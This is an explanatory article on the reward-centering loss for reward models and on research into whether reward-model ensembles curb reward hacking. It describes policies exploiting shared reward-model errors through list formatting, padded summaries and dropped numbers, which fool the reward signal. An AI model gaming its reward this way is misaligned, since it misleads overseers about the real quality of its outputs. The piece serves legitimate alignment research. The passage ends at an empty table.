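# Reward centering in reward-model training, and the study of reward-model ensembles it came from

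## What is the centering loss, and what does it correct?

Reward centering is an extra term in the loss function for training reward models, the models that score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. It pushes the scores of the two responses in each training pair to sum to zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) so that they could combine the scores of several reward models. Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL now offers it as `center_rewards_coefficient`. Naik and colleagues' *Reward Centering* (2024) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward while an agent learns.

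Pairwise comparisons determine the difference between two scores but not their absolute values. The centering loss addresses this gap, which is mostly harmless for a single reward model but can reverse the result when several models are used together.

### Reward models and their uses

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the score r(x, y). In the standard design, a language model processes the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its internal representation of the last token into the score. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design and includes code for it.

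The training data are preference pairs. In each pair, a person has marked one response to a prompt as preferred (y+) and another response to the same prompt as rejected (y−). Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give absolute scores. In early experiments described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labelers had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores.

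Something then has to turn comparisons into scores, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring y+ over y− is

σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), averaged over all pairs, so it pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's.

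The finished reward model can steer a language model, the policy, in two main ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy as it is: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_ref. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty partly because a reward model is only trustworthy on text that resembles its training data.

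A policy optimized hard enough against a reward model starts to raise its score by exploiting the model's errors, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Human labelers judged the summaries to be better after light optimization. With more optimization, human preference fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores correlated negatively with human preference.

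A natural defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they do not all make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues tried four ways of combining the scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. They needed the centering loss to make some of these rules meaningful.

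### An offset that training cannot detect

Take any reward model and add to its scores a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Every response to a given prompt gains the same amount, and the difference within a pair stays where it was:

(r(x, y+) + C(x)) − (r(x, y−) + C(x)) = r(x, y+) − r(x, y−).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. A model that scores two answers at 0.5 and −0.5 fits the data as well as one that scores them at 10.5 and 9.5. This offset can also vary by prompt, for example +10 for one and −3 for the next.

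*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares reward scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. In a reward model, the same kind of shift can happen separately for each prompt, because responses to different prompts are normally never compared with each other. The scores of all responses to one prompt can therefore move up or down together without affecting any predicted preference between them.

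When all items are compared in a single pool, statisticians have long added a constraint on the scores. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, the scores of all items must sum to zero, which picks one solution out of the infinitely many that fit equally well. A reward model would need one such constraint for every prompt. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't need these constraints, so Eisenstein and colleagues left them uncentered. Those labels determine the scores themselves as well as the differences between them.

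Does the offset matter? With one reward model, hardly. In best-of-n all n candidates answer the same prompt, so all of them gain the same C(x) and the winner stays the winner. In RLHF the average score rises by the average of C(x) over the prompts, whatever the policy does, so the policy that was best before is still best. The same result follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which Rafailov and colleagues use in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

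π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

An offset shared by all responses to a prompt can still affect how training reaches the optimum. Reinforcement learning estimates its updates from sampled responses and weights each response by its reward. If every reward for a prompt is 10 points higher, the updates strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, and these extra pushes cancel only on average over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving this offset in can give the updates high variance and make learning unstable.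 The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, often a learned estimate of the expected reward, though that estimate can be hard to train.

### How offsets break an ensemble

Members of an ensemble start from different random seeds, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not push them toward the same C(x). Eisenstein and colleagues point out that order statistics such as the median and the minimum are meaningless when C(x) differs between members.

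In a hypothetical example, three reward models score two responses, A and B, to one prompt. Models 1 and 2 score A one point above B, and model 3 scores B one point above A. Adding constant offsets of +10, −10 and 0 to their respective scores changes neither how well each model fits its training data nor how it ranks the two responses.

| | A, no offsets | B, no offsets | A, with offsets | B, with offsets |
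|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
| Model 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Without offsets, the median score is higher for A, in line with the majority of models. With them, it is higher for B, because model 3's score is now the middle one for both responses and the median repeats its minority ranking. Offsets much smaller than 10 can also reverse the median's ranking. In this example, anything beyond half a point in each direction is enough, such as +0.6 and −0.6.

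The minimum fails in a similar way. When the offsets are large, the member with the lowest offset gives the minimum score for every response, so the ensemble reduces to one arbitrarily chosen reward model. The offsets don't change how the mean compares A and B, because they add the same amount to both.

An offset in one model can change which response wins under the mean minus the standard deviation. If model 1 has an offset of +10 and models 2 and 3 have none, the scores for A are 10.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.97. The scores for B are 9.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of about 3.17 and a standard deviation of about 4.50. A gets −1.47 and B gets −1.33, so B wins, although A would have won without the offset. An offset of +1 is enough to reverse the choice. Model 1 scores A above B, so the offset moves its score for A further from the other two models'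 scores than its score for B. That extra distance increases A's standard deviation, which the rule subtracts as if it were disagreement about A.

Ensembles are appealing as a defense against reward hacking because cautious rules for combining their scores can lower a response's score when the members disagree. These rules fail when each member has an arbitrary offset, because real disagreement is then impossible to tell from a difference in offsets. A developer who only wanted the mean score could do without centering, at least for choosing between responses.

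### The centering loss

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the position of the scores by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each preference pair it is

η · (r(x, y+) + r(x, y−))²,

where η, the centering coefficient, is a small positive number. They used 0.01 for both of their tasks with preference pairs.

It helps to rewrite the loss in terms of the sum and the difference of the two scores. Let s = r(x, y+) + r(x, y−) and d = r(x, y+) − r(x, y−). The loss for the pair becomes

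−log σ(d) + η s².

The Bradley-Terry term depends only on d, and the penalty depends only on s. If each response appears in just one pair, and the model is flexible enough to set the two scores freely, training can bring s to zero without changing d. The scores are then d/2 and −d/2. Each term's gradient moves the two scores by equal amounts, in opposite directions for the Bradley-Terry term and in the same direction for the penalty.

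Model 1 from the example, with its scores of 10.5 and 9.5, has s = 20 and d = 1. If A is the preferred response, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.31 and the penalty at η = 0.01 is 4, so nearly all of the loss comes from the offset. Shifting both scores down by 10 removes the penalty and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. For an offset of half a point, the penalty is only 0.01. The pull towards zero is therefore strong for large offsets but weak for small ones, and small offsets were enough to distort the median above. In principle, even a weak pull eventually removes the offset, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on it, but a short training run may stop before then.

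A real reward model cannot set each score independently, because it computes all of them with the same weights. A change that recenters one pair may therefore disturb another, and the sums are not guaranteed to stay near zero on prompts outside the training data. The derivation shows that the two parts of the loss do not inherently conflict.

A centered score of zero marks the midpoint of the two responses that people compared. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another will both straddle zero, so a score of 1 on the first prompt and a score of 1 on the second need not mean equal quality. Ensemble members trained on the same pairs share the same midpoints, which is enough for combining their scores. To put different prompts on one scale, people would have to compare responses across prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based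 Reward Modeling*, argue for such comparisons, but as a way to train better reward models. If there were enough of them to link all the prompts, only a single constant added to every score would remain undetermined.

The plus sign before the penalty in Equation 2 of *Helping or Herding?* is almost certainly a mistake. The equation adds the penalty to a maximum-likelihood objective, which is maximised, so the formula as written rewards sums far from zero, without limit. The surrounding text says the term pushes the sums towards zero. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which links TRL's settings to the papers behind them, gives the formula as a loss to minimise, with the squared sum as a penalty.

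### When a response appears in several pairs

The separation of s and d is clean only if each response is compared with just one other. Sun and colleagues describe this as the typical situation in reward modeling, with N responses and only N/2 comparisons. One important exception is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained on every pair in the ranking, which makes 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

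Consider three responses, with A preferred to B, B to C, and A to C. For all three pairs to sum to zero, all three scores would have to be zero, and then the model could not rank anything. The best compromise has the form (k, 0, −k). Its pair sums are k, −k and 0, so the penalty comes to 2ηk² and grows with the spread of the scores. The total loss over the three pairs is

2 · log(1 + e^(−k)) + log(1 + e^(−2k)) + 2ηk².

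Without the last term, the loss keeps falling as k rises, so k would grow without limit. With it, the loss is lowest where σ(−k) + σ(−2k) = 2ηk, which gives k of about 2.86 for η = 0.01 and about 1.35 for η = 0.1. At k = 2.86, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is about 95%, and further training will not raise it. The same penalty sets no such limit when there is only a single pair.

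The general formula makes the side effect plain. For K responses with scores r₁ to r_K, in which every response meets every other, the squared pair sums add up to

(K − 2) · (r₁² + … + r_K²) + (r₁ + … + r_K)².

The second part only centers the scores. The first part is an ordinary penalty on large scores, which is zero when K = 2 and grows with K. Squaring the sum of all K scores, rather than each pair's sum, would avoid this penalty. The statisticians' constraint also uses the sum of all K scores, and the scores (k, 0, −k) satisfy it however large k is.

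How much the shrinkage matters depends on how the reward model is used. In the three-response example it doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-n with one model would give the same answer. In RLHF the spread of the scores matters because the optimal policy depends on r/β, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, so halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β. Other factors also limit k in real training. People's labels conflict, which gives even the plain loss a finite optimum, and Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

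### Subtracting a mean after training

Centering predates 2023. The older method is to train the reward model first and shift its scores afterwards, as several early OpenAI papers did. Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, normalised the rewards to zero mean because the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem". They also used an ensemble, and normalised each member separately before averaging. Ibarz and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), repeated the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps.

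For those agents, the comparisons left only one constant in the reward undetermined. People compared short clips of equal length that began from different situations, which put all the clips on a common scale, so subtracting the overall mean reward was enough to fix the constant.

Researchers then applied this step to language models, where each prompt has its own offset. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts and samples from the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. All three removed a single global constant, which left the variation in C(x) between prompts. For example, if a reward model has an offset of +10 on half of its prompts and −10 on the other half, its overall mean is already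 zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

These teams needed only a sensible overall level, because each optimised a policy against one reward model at a time, and C(x) does not change the best policy in that case. *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's guide to TRL's reward-model trainer, introduces the centering loss as another way to get an average output of zero, besides computing the average and subtracting it. But the two are not interchangeable for an ensemble that takes the median. Only the centering loss helps there, because it acts on each prompt separately.

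Post-hoc centering can be done separately for each prompt if there is a baseline score to subtract. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that used a human-written answer to the same prompt as the baseline. A reward model's scores for that answer and for the policy's response include the same offset C(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it exactly. Best-of-n doesn't need a reference answer, because each ensemble member's mean score over the n candidates can serve as the baseline. In the three-model example, subtracting this mean brings every score back to 0.5 or −0.5 without changing training. In RLHF, the policy may write only one response per prompt, which leaves no group to average over, so without a reference answer the reward models must already be centered.

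## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

Ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues reported this in December 2023, using models that are small by today's standards, and later experiments have mostly supported it. An ensemble can correct mistakes that its members make separately, but not the ones they all make, which a policy tends to find under enough optimization.

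### A suspicion about pretraining

An early, discouraging result came from Gleave and Irving (2022), who tested in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* whether disagreement between reward models reveals where the models are wrong. They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each copy on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. If disagreement marks gaps in the models' knowledge, the models should learn faster when people label the comparisons with the most disagreement than when they label comparisons at random. Over 4,096 labels, the models did not learn significantly faster.

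To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the data and treated its preferences as the truth, so they could measure every ensemble member's error exactly. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was 0.36 at best. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (base, with 220 million parameters; large, with 770 million; and XL, with 3 billion). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Five models with different pretraining seeds form a pretrain ensemble.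 Five models that share a pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed form a finetune ensemble, which takes far less compute to train.

The study used three tasks. TL;DR uses the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 work, and Helpfulness uses conversations with an assistant in which people chose the more helpful reply. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles and the reward model scores whether the article supports the summary.

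Two larger models graded the results in place of people. One was a T5-XXL reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not been trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better of two responses.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data but often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best. At XL size, they picked the human-preferred TL;DR summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two models each chose the best of the 16 new summaries, they made the same choice 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% of the time if they shared one, compared with about 6% by chance.

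This is underspecification, where many different models fit the training data equally well but give different rewards on other data. Unlike the prompt offset, underspecification affects how each model ranks the responses, and the centering loss doesn't correct it.

Optimization makes the problem worse, because it selects the responses that one model overrates. For XL models on TL;DR, going from one sample to the best of 64 raised the selecting model's average score by 2.21 points. The increase was 89% as large under other models from the same pretraining and 76% as large under models from different pretrainings, so less than half of the shortfall shows up when the second model shares the first one's pretraining. Larger models didn't close the gap between pretrainings, which was about 20% at base size, 26% at large and 24% at XL. RLHF also widened the disagreements, most of all when the KL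 penalty was weak.

### How much the ensembles helped

In best-of-n, both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model. The table shows win rates at XL size. The win rate is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble scores a response by averaging its members' scores.

| | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
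| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles best on TL;DR, but its ratings of the ensembles did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

The choice of aggregator mattered less. For XL pretrain ensembles on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean, and the mean was usually the best or close to it in other settings too. The cautious rules, which made centering necessary, did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models on TL;DR, where the mean minus the standard deviation reached 73.1% against 72.1% for the mean.

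Reward hacking became visible with RLHF, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for Helpfulness policies trained with base-size reward models. A smaller KL weight β (written λ in the paper) lets the policy drift further.

| β | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
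| 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |

All three policies get worse when β falls from 0.05 to 0.025, although the reward they were optimizing rises. The pretrain ensemble's policy declines the least and is still fairly good at a setting where the single model's policy has collapsed. With XL reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score kept rising as the penalty weakened, from 2.551 at β = 0.025 to 2.651 at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty tested, while the single model's score fell from 2.321 to 2.245.

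Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as policies drifted further, even with XL reward models. T5-XXL's scores had suggested that a pretrain ensemble of large enough models might solve the problem, but T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so its scores probably didn't reflect some of the hacking.

On XSum/NLI the ensembles gained little, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that all reward models for factuality share an easy exploit, which is to write very short summaries, because these contain little that could be wrong.

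### Mistakes that every member makes

The researchers then looked for specific exploits, using large-size reward models and pretrain ensembles that averaged their members' scores. On Helpfulness, the policy learned to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data had this format. After RLHF, the share rose to about 50% with three of the five members used alone and with the ensemble, so averaging in the other two members did not prevent the increase.

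TL;DR summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. XSum/NLI summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

To explain why the ensemble doesn't detect the reward hacking, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two options are about equally good, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, people's preferred TL;DR summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so any competent reward model learns that longer is a bit better. The data contain little to indicate where this stops being true, so all five models extrapolate in the same direction and give overlong summaries higher scores. Because the models agree, a rule that penalizes disagreement doesn't lower those scores.

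Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics. They write each model's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate of convergence for averages of reward models from separate training runs, but these averages converge to a value that includes any error the runs share.

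Afrin and Shihab also show that in best-of-n, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v · log n) on average, apart from the offset, if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here v measures the spread of the ensemble's mean error. An ensemble lowers v, but the bound still grows slowly with n. Going from 64 samples to 4,096 raises it by about 41%.

An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate models would give if long answers really were better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as a human judgment or a checkable answer. Even with centered scores, disagreement between members measures only the errors they don't share.

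### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) came out two months before *Helping or Herding?* and reported that ensembles with cautious aggregators "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. Instead of human labelers, the researchers used a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses and later to judge the policies. They trained reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

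"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Overoptimization did not occur when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking their minimum or their mean minus a variance penalty, but it did occur with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In RLHF, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

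The most likely reason Coste and colleagues reached a better verdict on ensembles is their choice of judge. In the gold setup, an answer is good by definition if the gold model scores it highly. If the gold model overrates long answers and the smaller models learn this from its labels, a policy that pads its answers counts as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this explanation, since PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on the same preferences, revealed more hacking than T5-XXL. Diversity can't explain the better verdict, because Coste and colleagues used finetune ensembles, the weaker kind. Gentler best-of-n can't explain it either, because Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 samples.

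The kind of error may also matter. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that every member could learn, so the mistakes they cause should vary more between members than a bias toward lists does. Coste and colleagues did find that their ensembles disagreed much more when the labels were noisy, and cautious rules depend on that disagreement.

Two further differences made their RLHF test easier. Their preference data came from the fine-tuned model that the policy started from, whereas the Helpfulness replies came from a different and much larger model, so that policy's outputs differed more from the preference data from the start. They also trained for 3,000 steps and tracked the score along the way, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. Step counts from different setups aren't directly comparable, but a longer run gives a policy more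 time to find an exploit. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Cheaper ensembles

Few developers would pretrain five language models to get one reward signal, and much of the later work tries to get an ensemble's benefits with fewer resources. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. The trained parameters of the whole ensemble amounted to only 1.25% of Llama 2 7B's parameter count. But ordinary LoRA members were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates, so the team added a training term that pushes the members' matrices apart.

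With Llama 2, this raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from 71.0% for the plain LoRA ensemble to 72.0%. It made no difference to accuracy on summaries, but disagreement within the ensemble now rose gradually as the policy drifted, instead of rising sharply early on and then no longer being useful as a warning. A policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward still overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean stopped this, at least as measured by a gold model. That model had also labeled the summary data, so the result has the same weakness as Coste and colleagues'.

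*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs even less compute, in which three linear output layers share one model. This design also reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model, again as judged by a gold model. But Eisenstein and colleagues recommend the opposite of members that share nearly all their weights, and judging with a gold model is a poor way to detect the drawbacks of that sharing.

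Another approach merges several models into one. WARM (2024) averages the weights of separately trained reward models. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead copies some of a model's layers into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data, and merges them back into a single model by weighted averaging. A merged model produces one score with one offset per prompt, so there are no separate scores to aggregate and centering isn't needed for that purpose.

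In Fu and Xue's tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble and one for a single model.

The gains in quality are less certain. Policies trained with the best version of UMM-RM beat those trained with the ensemble's mean in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. A version with fewer active experts lost to the mean more often than it won. The gold scores also peaked and then declined, so some reward hacking remained. The single-model baseline was oddly weak, choosing the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

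### Would different base models help?

The pretraining runs in *Helping or Herding?* used different random seeds but the same architecture and text. Models from different developers differ much more, and many are free to download, so they are an obvious source of diversity for an ensemble.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give some reason for hope in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings, then had them score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar gap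 persisted between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two.

If every member of an ensemble were built on the same base model, they would all inherit its leaning, and no aggregator could detect it. Using that base for the policy too may add another problem. In one test in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reward models ranked text from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. Mixing bases should weaken both effects. But a preference for one-word answers about love or freedom is quite different from a weakness for padded summaries. Models from every developer might share that weakness, so mixing bases might not correct it.

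Direct tests of mixed ensembles have so far been small. Afrin and Shihab had five judges from three model families choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Averaging all five judges picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, and no other way of combining the judges did measurably better. The model that wrote the answers was so weak that most problems had no correct answer among the 32, which makes it hard to tell the methods apart.

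In a related audit, they estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error that all four share. Both of their two-judge panels came from a single family, so the audit can't show whether mixing families helps.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy to solve school math problems, using several language models to evaluate its solutions. The researchers could check the answers, so they could compare the reward with actual accuracy. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with one evaluator.

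## What difference does the centering loss make in practice?

The centering loss barely changes how often a single reward model picks the better of two responses. It does change how scores compare across prompts, which helps with some tasks and may hurt with others. There is no good evidence that it reduces reward hacking, although some documentation includes that claim.

### The option in software

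Hugging Face's TRL has offered the centering loss as an option since 2024, and the *TRL documentation* described it by October of that year. The loss is off unless the user sets `center_rewards_coefficient`. Hugging Face recommends 0.01, the value in Eisenstein and colleagues' table of hyperparameters.

EasyDeL (2025), a library for training models in the JAX framework, computes the centering loss in a few steps. For each batch, its source code adds the two scores in each pair, squares each sum and averages the squares. It then multiplies the average by the coefficient and adds the result to the Bradley-Terry loss. The model has already computed both scores, so the extra computation is negligible.

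EasyDeL's default coefficient is 0.1, ten times TRL's recommended value, although the example in EasyDeL's documentation uses 0.01. The documentation says the term is meant to prevent "reward drift" but cites no experiment. The higher value matters most when each response appears in several pairs, because the penalty then also shrinks the scores. In the earlier example with three ranked responses, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B can't rise above about 79% with a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 95% at 0.01.

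The metrics TRL logs can help show whether the centering term is working. They are the mean, minimum and maximum reward, the accuracy, and the margin, which is the average difference between the preferred and the rejected score. The mean reward should approach zero, but a mean near zero is weak evidence on its own because offsets of opposite sign cancel out. With offsets of +10 and −10, for example, the minimum and maximum would be near −10 and +10 even if the margin were only 1. A range that wide relative to the margin is a warning sign, though a few pairs with very large margins could also produce it.

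A better check is to compute the midpoint of the two scores for each held-out pair and look at how much the midpoints vary. TRL's standard metrics don't include this, but computing it takes only a few lines of code. Accuracy and margin depend only on differences between scores, so they can show whether the penalty is interfering with learning the preferences, but not whether the scores are centered. The loss is also a poor guide, since EasyDeL adds the penalty to the validation loss too, so runs with different coefficients can't be compared on it.

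Even a well-centered reward model can give a policy's outputs a positive average score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tables, a single TL;DR summary, with no selection among samples, scores an average of 0.60 with base-size reward models, 0.79 with large ones and 0.67 with XL ones. The Helpfulness averages range from 0.59 to 0.73. Zero marks the midpoint between a preferred and a rejected response, and the researchers had already fine-tuned the Helpfulness policy on preferred responses, so its outputs would be expected to score above zero. Imperfect centering on new text could also contribute. A developer who needs the policy's average reward to be zero still has to subtract the mean.

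People sometimes credit Meta's Llama 2 team with the centering loss, apparently because they confuse it with another option in TRL. In its index of papers, Hugging Face credits the team with adding a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss, which becomes −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) − m). The margin is larger for pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, so the model learns to separate those scores more. The margin doesn't affect the prompt offset, which still cancels in the difference. Early versions of the TRL guide described the two options one after the other, which may have contributed to the confusion.

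### The claim about reward hacking

According to *reward trainer*, a version of the TRL documentation hosted on Mintlify, encouraging mean-zero rewards "helps with reward hacking". Hugging Face's own guide gives only the narrower reason that the Bradley-Terry model does not determine where the scores are centered. The broader claim may come from the full title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper, which mentions reward hacking in connection with ensembles, not centering.

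Eisenstein and colleagues report no run on preference pairs without the centering loss. Their experiments compare one centered model with several, so the improvements they found come from using several. Centering does not seem to be a strong defense by itself, since the Helpfulness policy trained against a single base-size centered model collapsed when the KL penalty was weak.

Centering also seems unlikely to help directly. If a reward model overrates long answers, removing the prompt offset shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so long answers keep the same advantage and training still favors padding.

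Centering probably did little to reduce reward hacking. It makes the median and the minimum usable as ways to combine an ensemble's scores, and those rules could make the ensemble more robust. But in the ensemble study the mean usually did about as well or better, and choosing between responses by their mean score doesn't require centering.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, do target overoptimization with a similar-sounding method. They add a term that pushes the sum of all rewards in a training batch towards zero. By overoptimization they mean that the reward model fits its training data too closely and then does worse on unfamiliar inputs, which they attribute to excessive variation in the size of the model's internal representations. Their results can't be carried over to the centering loss, because a batch can sum to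 zero while its prompts have large offsets that cancel out. For the same reason, their term can't be relied on to align ensemble members.

### Tests of the term itself

BaseReward's developers, who built a reward model for text and images in 2025, tried centering-loss weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the loss out of their default recipe. That suggests it brought them no clear benefit.

The most informative test is in *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains reward models for individual users. Each user has labeled only a few dozen to 150 pairs, so the researchers also use a large pool of unlabeled responses. They first train a model on the labeled pairs. For each user, they then estimate how likely a response with a given score is to be the preferred one in its pair. They use this estimate to label the pool, keep the labels they are confident about, and train a new model on both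 sets of data.

The second step needs scores that are comparable between prompts, because each response in the pool is the only one for its prompt. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Centering each pair at zero changes its scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of zero then separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

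Their penalty is the square of the pair's mean score, which is a quarter of the squared sum, so their weight of 0.01 corresponds to η = 0.0025 in Eisenstein and colleagues' version. To separate the effects of centering and the unlabeled data, they trained models with and without each. The table shows how often the models picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from users included in training.

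| | Labels only | Labels, centered | Unlabeled data added | Unlabeled data added, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
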